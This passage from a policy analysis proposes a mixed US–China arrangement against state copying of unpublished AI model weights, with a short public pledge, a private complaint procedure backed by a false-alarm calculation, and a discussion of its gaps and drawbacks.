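A mixed design keeps the public part very short. Each government would announce that it will not copy, keep or use the unpublished weights of a model developed in the other country without the developer's permission. The announcement would also rule out attempting this or knowingly helping anyone else do it. The ban would cover both intrusions and the use of insiders, for any purpose, including national security. Because the ban on copying is complete, announcing it would not be an admission that either government had ever copied weights.

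The procedure for complaints would stay private. Officials would agree in advance what evidence obliges the accused side to investigate, who receives it and how long they have to answer. A developer that saw several terabytes leave its network would tell its own government, which would pass on enough technical detail for the other side to investigate. If no adequate answer came within, for example, 30 days, ministers would take up the case. After that, the accuser could still go public.

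Private handling is useful partly because the first alarm can be wrong. Suppose one intrusion in twenty into AI developers' networks is an attempt to copy weights, and that an alarm goes off in 90 percent of those cases and in 2 percent of the others. The chance that a given alarm is a real attempt is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

Three alarms in ten would be false, so if Washington announced every one, it would soon wrongly accuse Beijing several times and weaken Beijing's reasons to comply. A private inquiry avoids this and also lets the accused government discipline a unit or a contractor without appearing to give in.

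The incident channel agreed in September could carry such complaints, although neither government has proposed this. Warnings that criminals have copied a powerful model would be an easier first use, because they accuse neither government. Bessent has named non-state actors among the subjects the two sides need to discuss, according to Zhao. After exchanging several such warnings, officials would know each other and what evidence the other side finds convincing before one of them had to accuse the other.

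The pledge would leave out distillation and the observation of a rival's projects. The governments disagree about distillation, and each could publish its own position, as the United States and China did over Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué. They would probably not mention observation, since neither could endorse it publicly. Diplomats call a deliberate gap of this sort "constructive ambiguity". Verdier warns that a disagreement hidden in this way is likely to return. Here it would return the first time a company found a foreign agent reading its research notes, because officials would have to decide whether he had also come for the weights.

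Private complaints have a drawback. A government could bury a well-founded complaint to protect a trade deal, and the developer whose model was stolen might never hear why nothing happened. Washington would be especially tempted to do this while it renews a truce every few months. A fixed deadline limits this risk, as do private security companies that publish what they find. Congress can also act as a check if the procedure is negotiated by the State Department rather than the intelligence agencies, which are exempt from the Case Act. Negotiating through the State Department also leaves the next administration a record of what both sides promised.

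The design does little about thefts that leave no trace. A thief who copied the weights slowly enough to escape notice would face no complaint, public or private, and if investigators did trace him, nobody could verify a promise to delete the copy. The pledge could reduce some of this harm by forbidding each government to let its companies use a stolen model. Companies sell access to the public, so the original developer can test their products for signs of the stolen model. A state could still keep the model for its own analysts, but it would lose the commercial gain and have to hide the model from its own industry.
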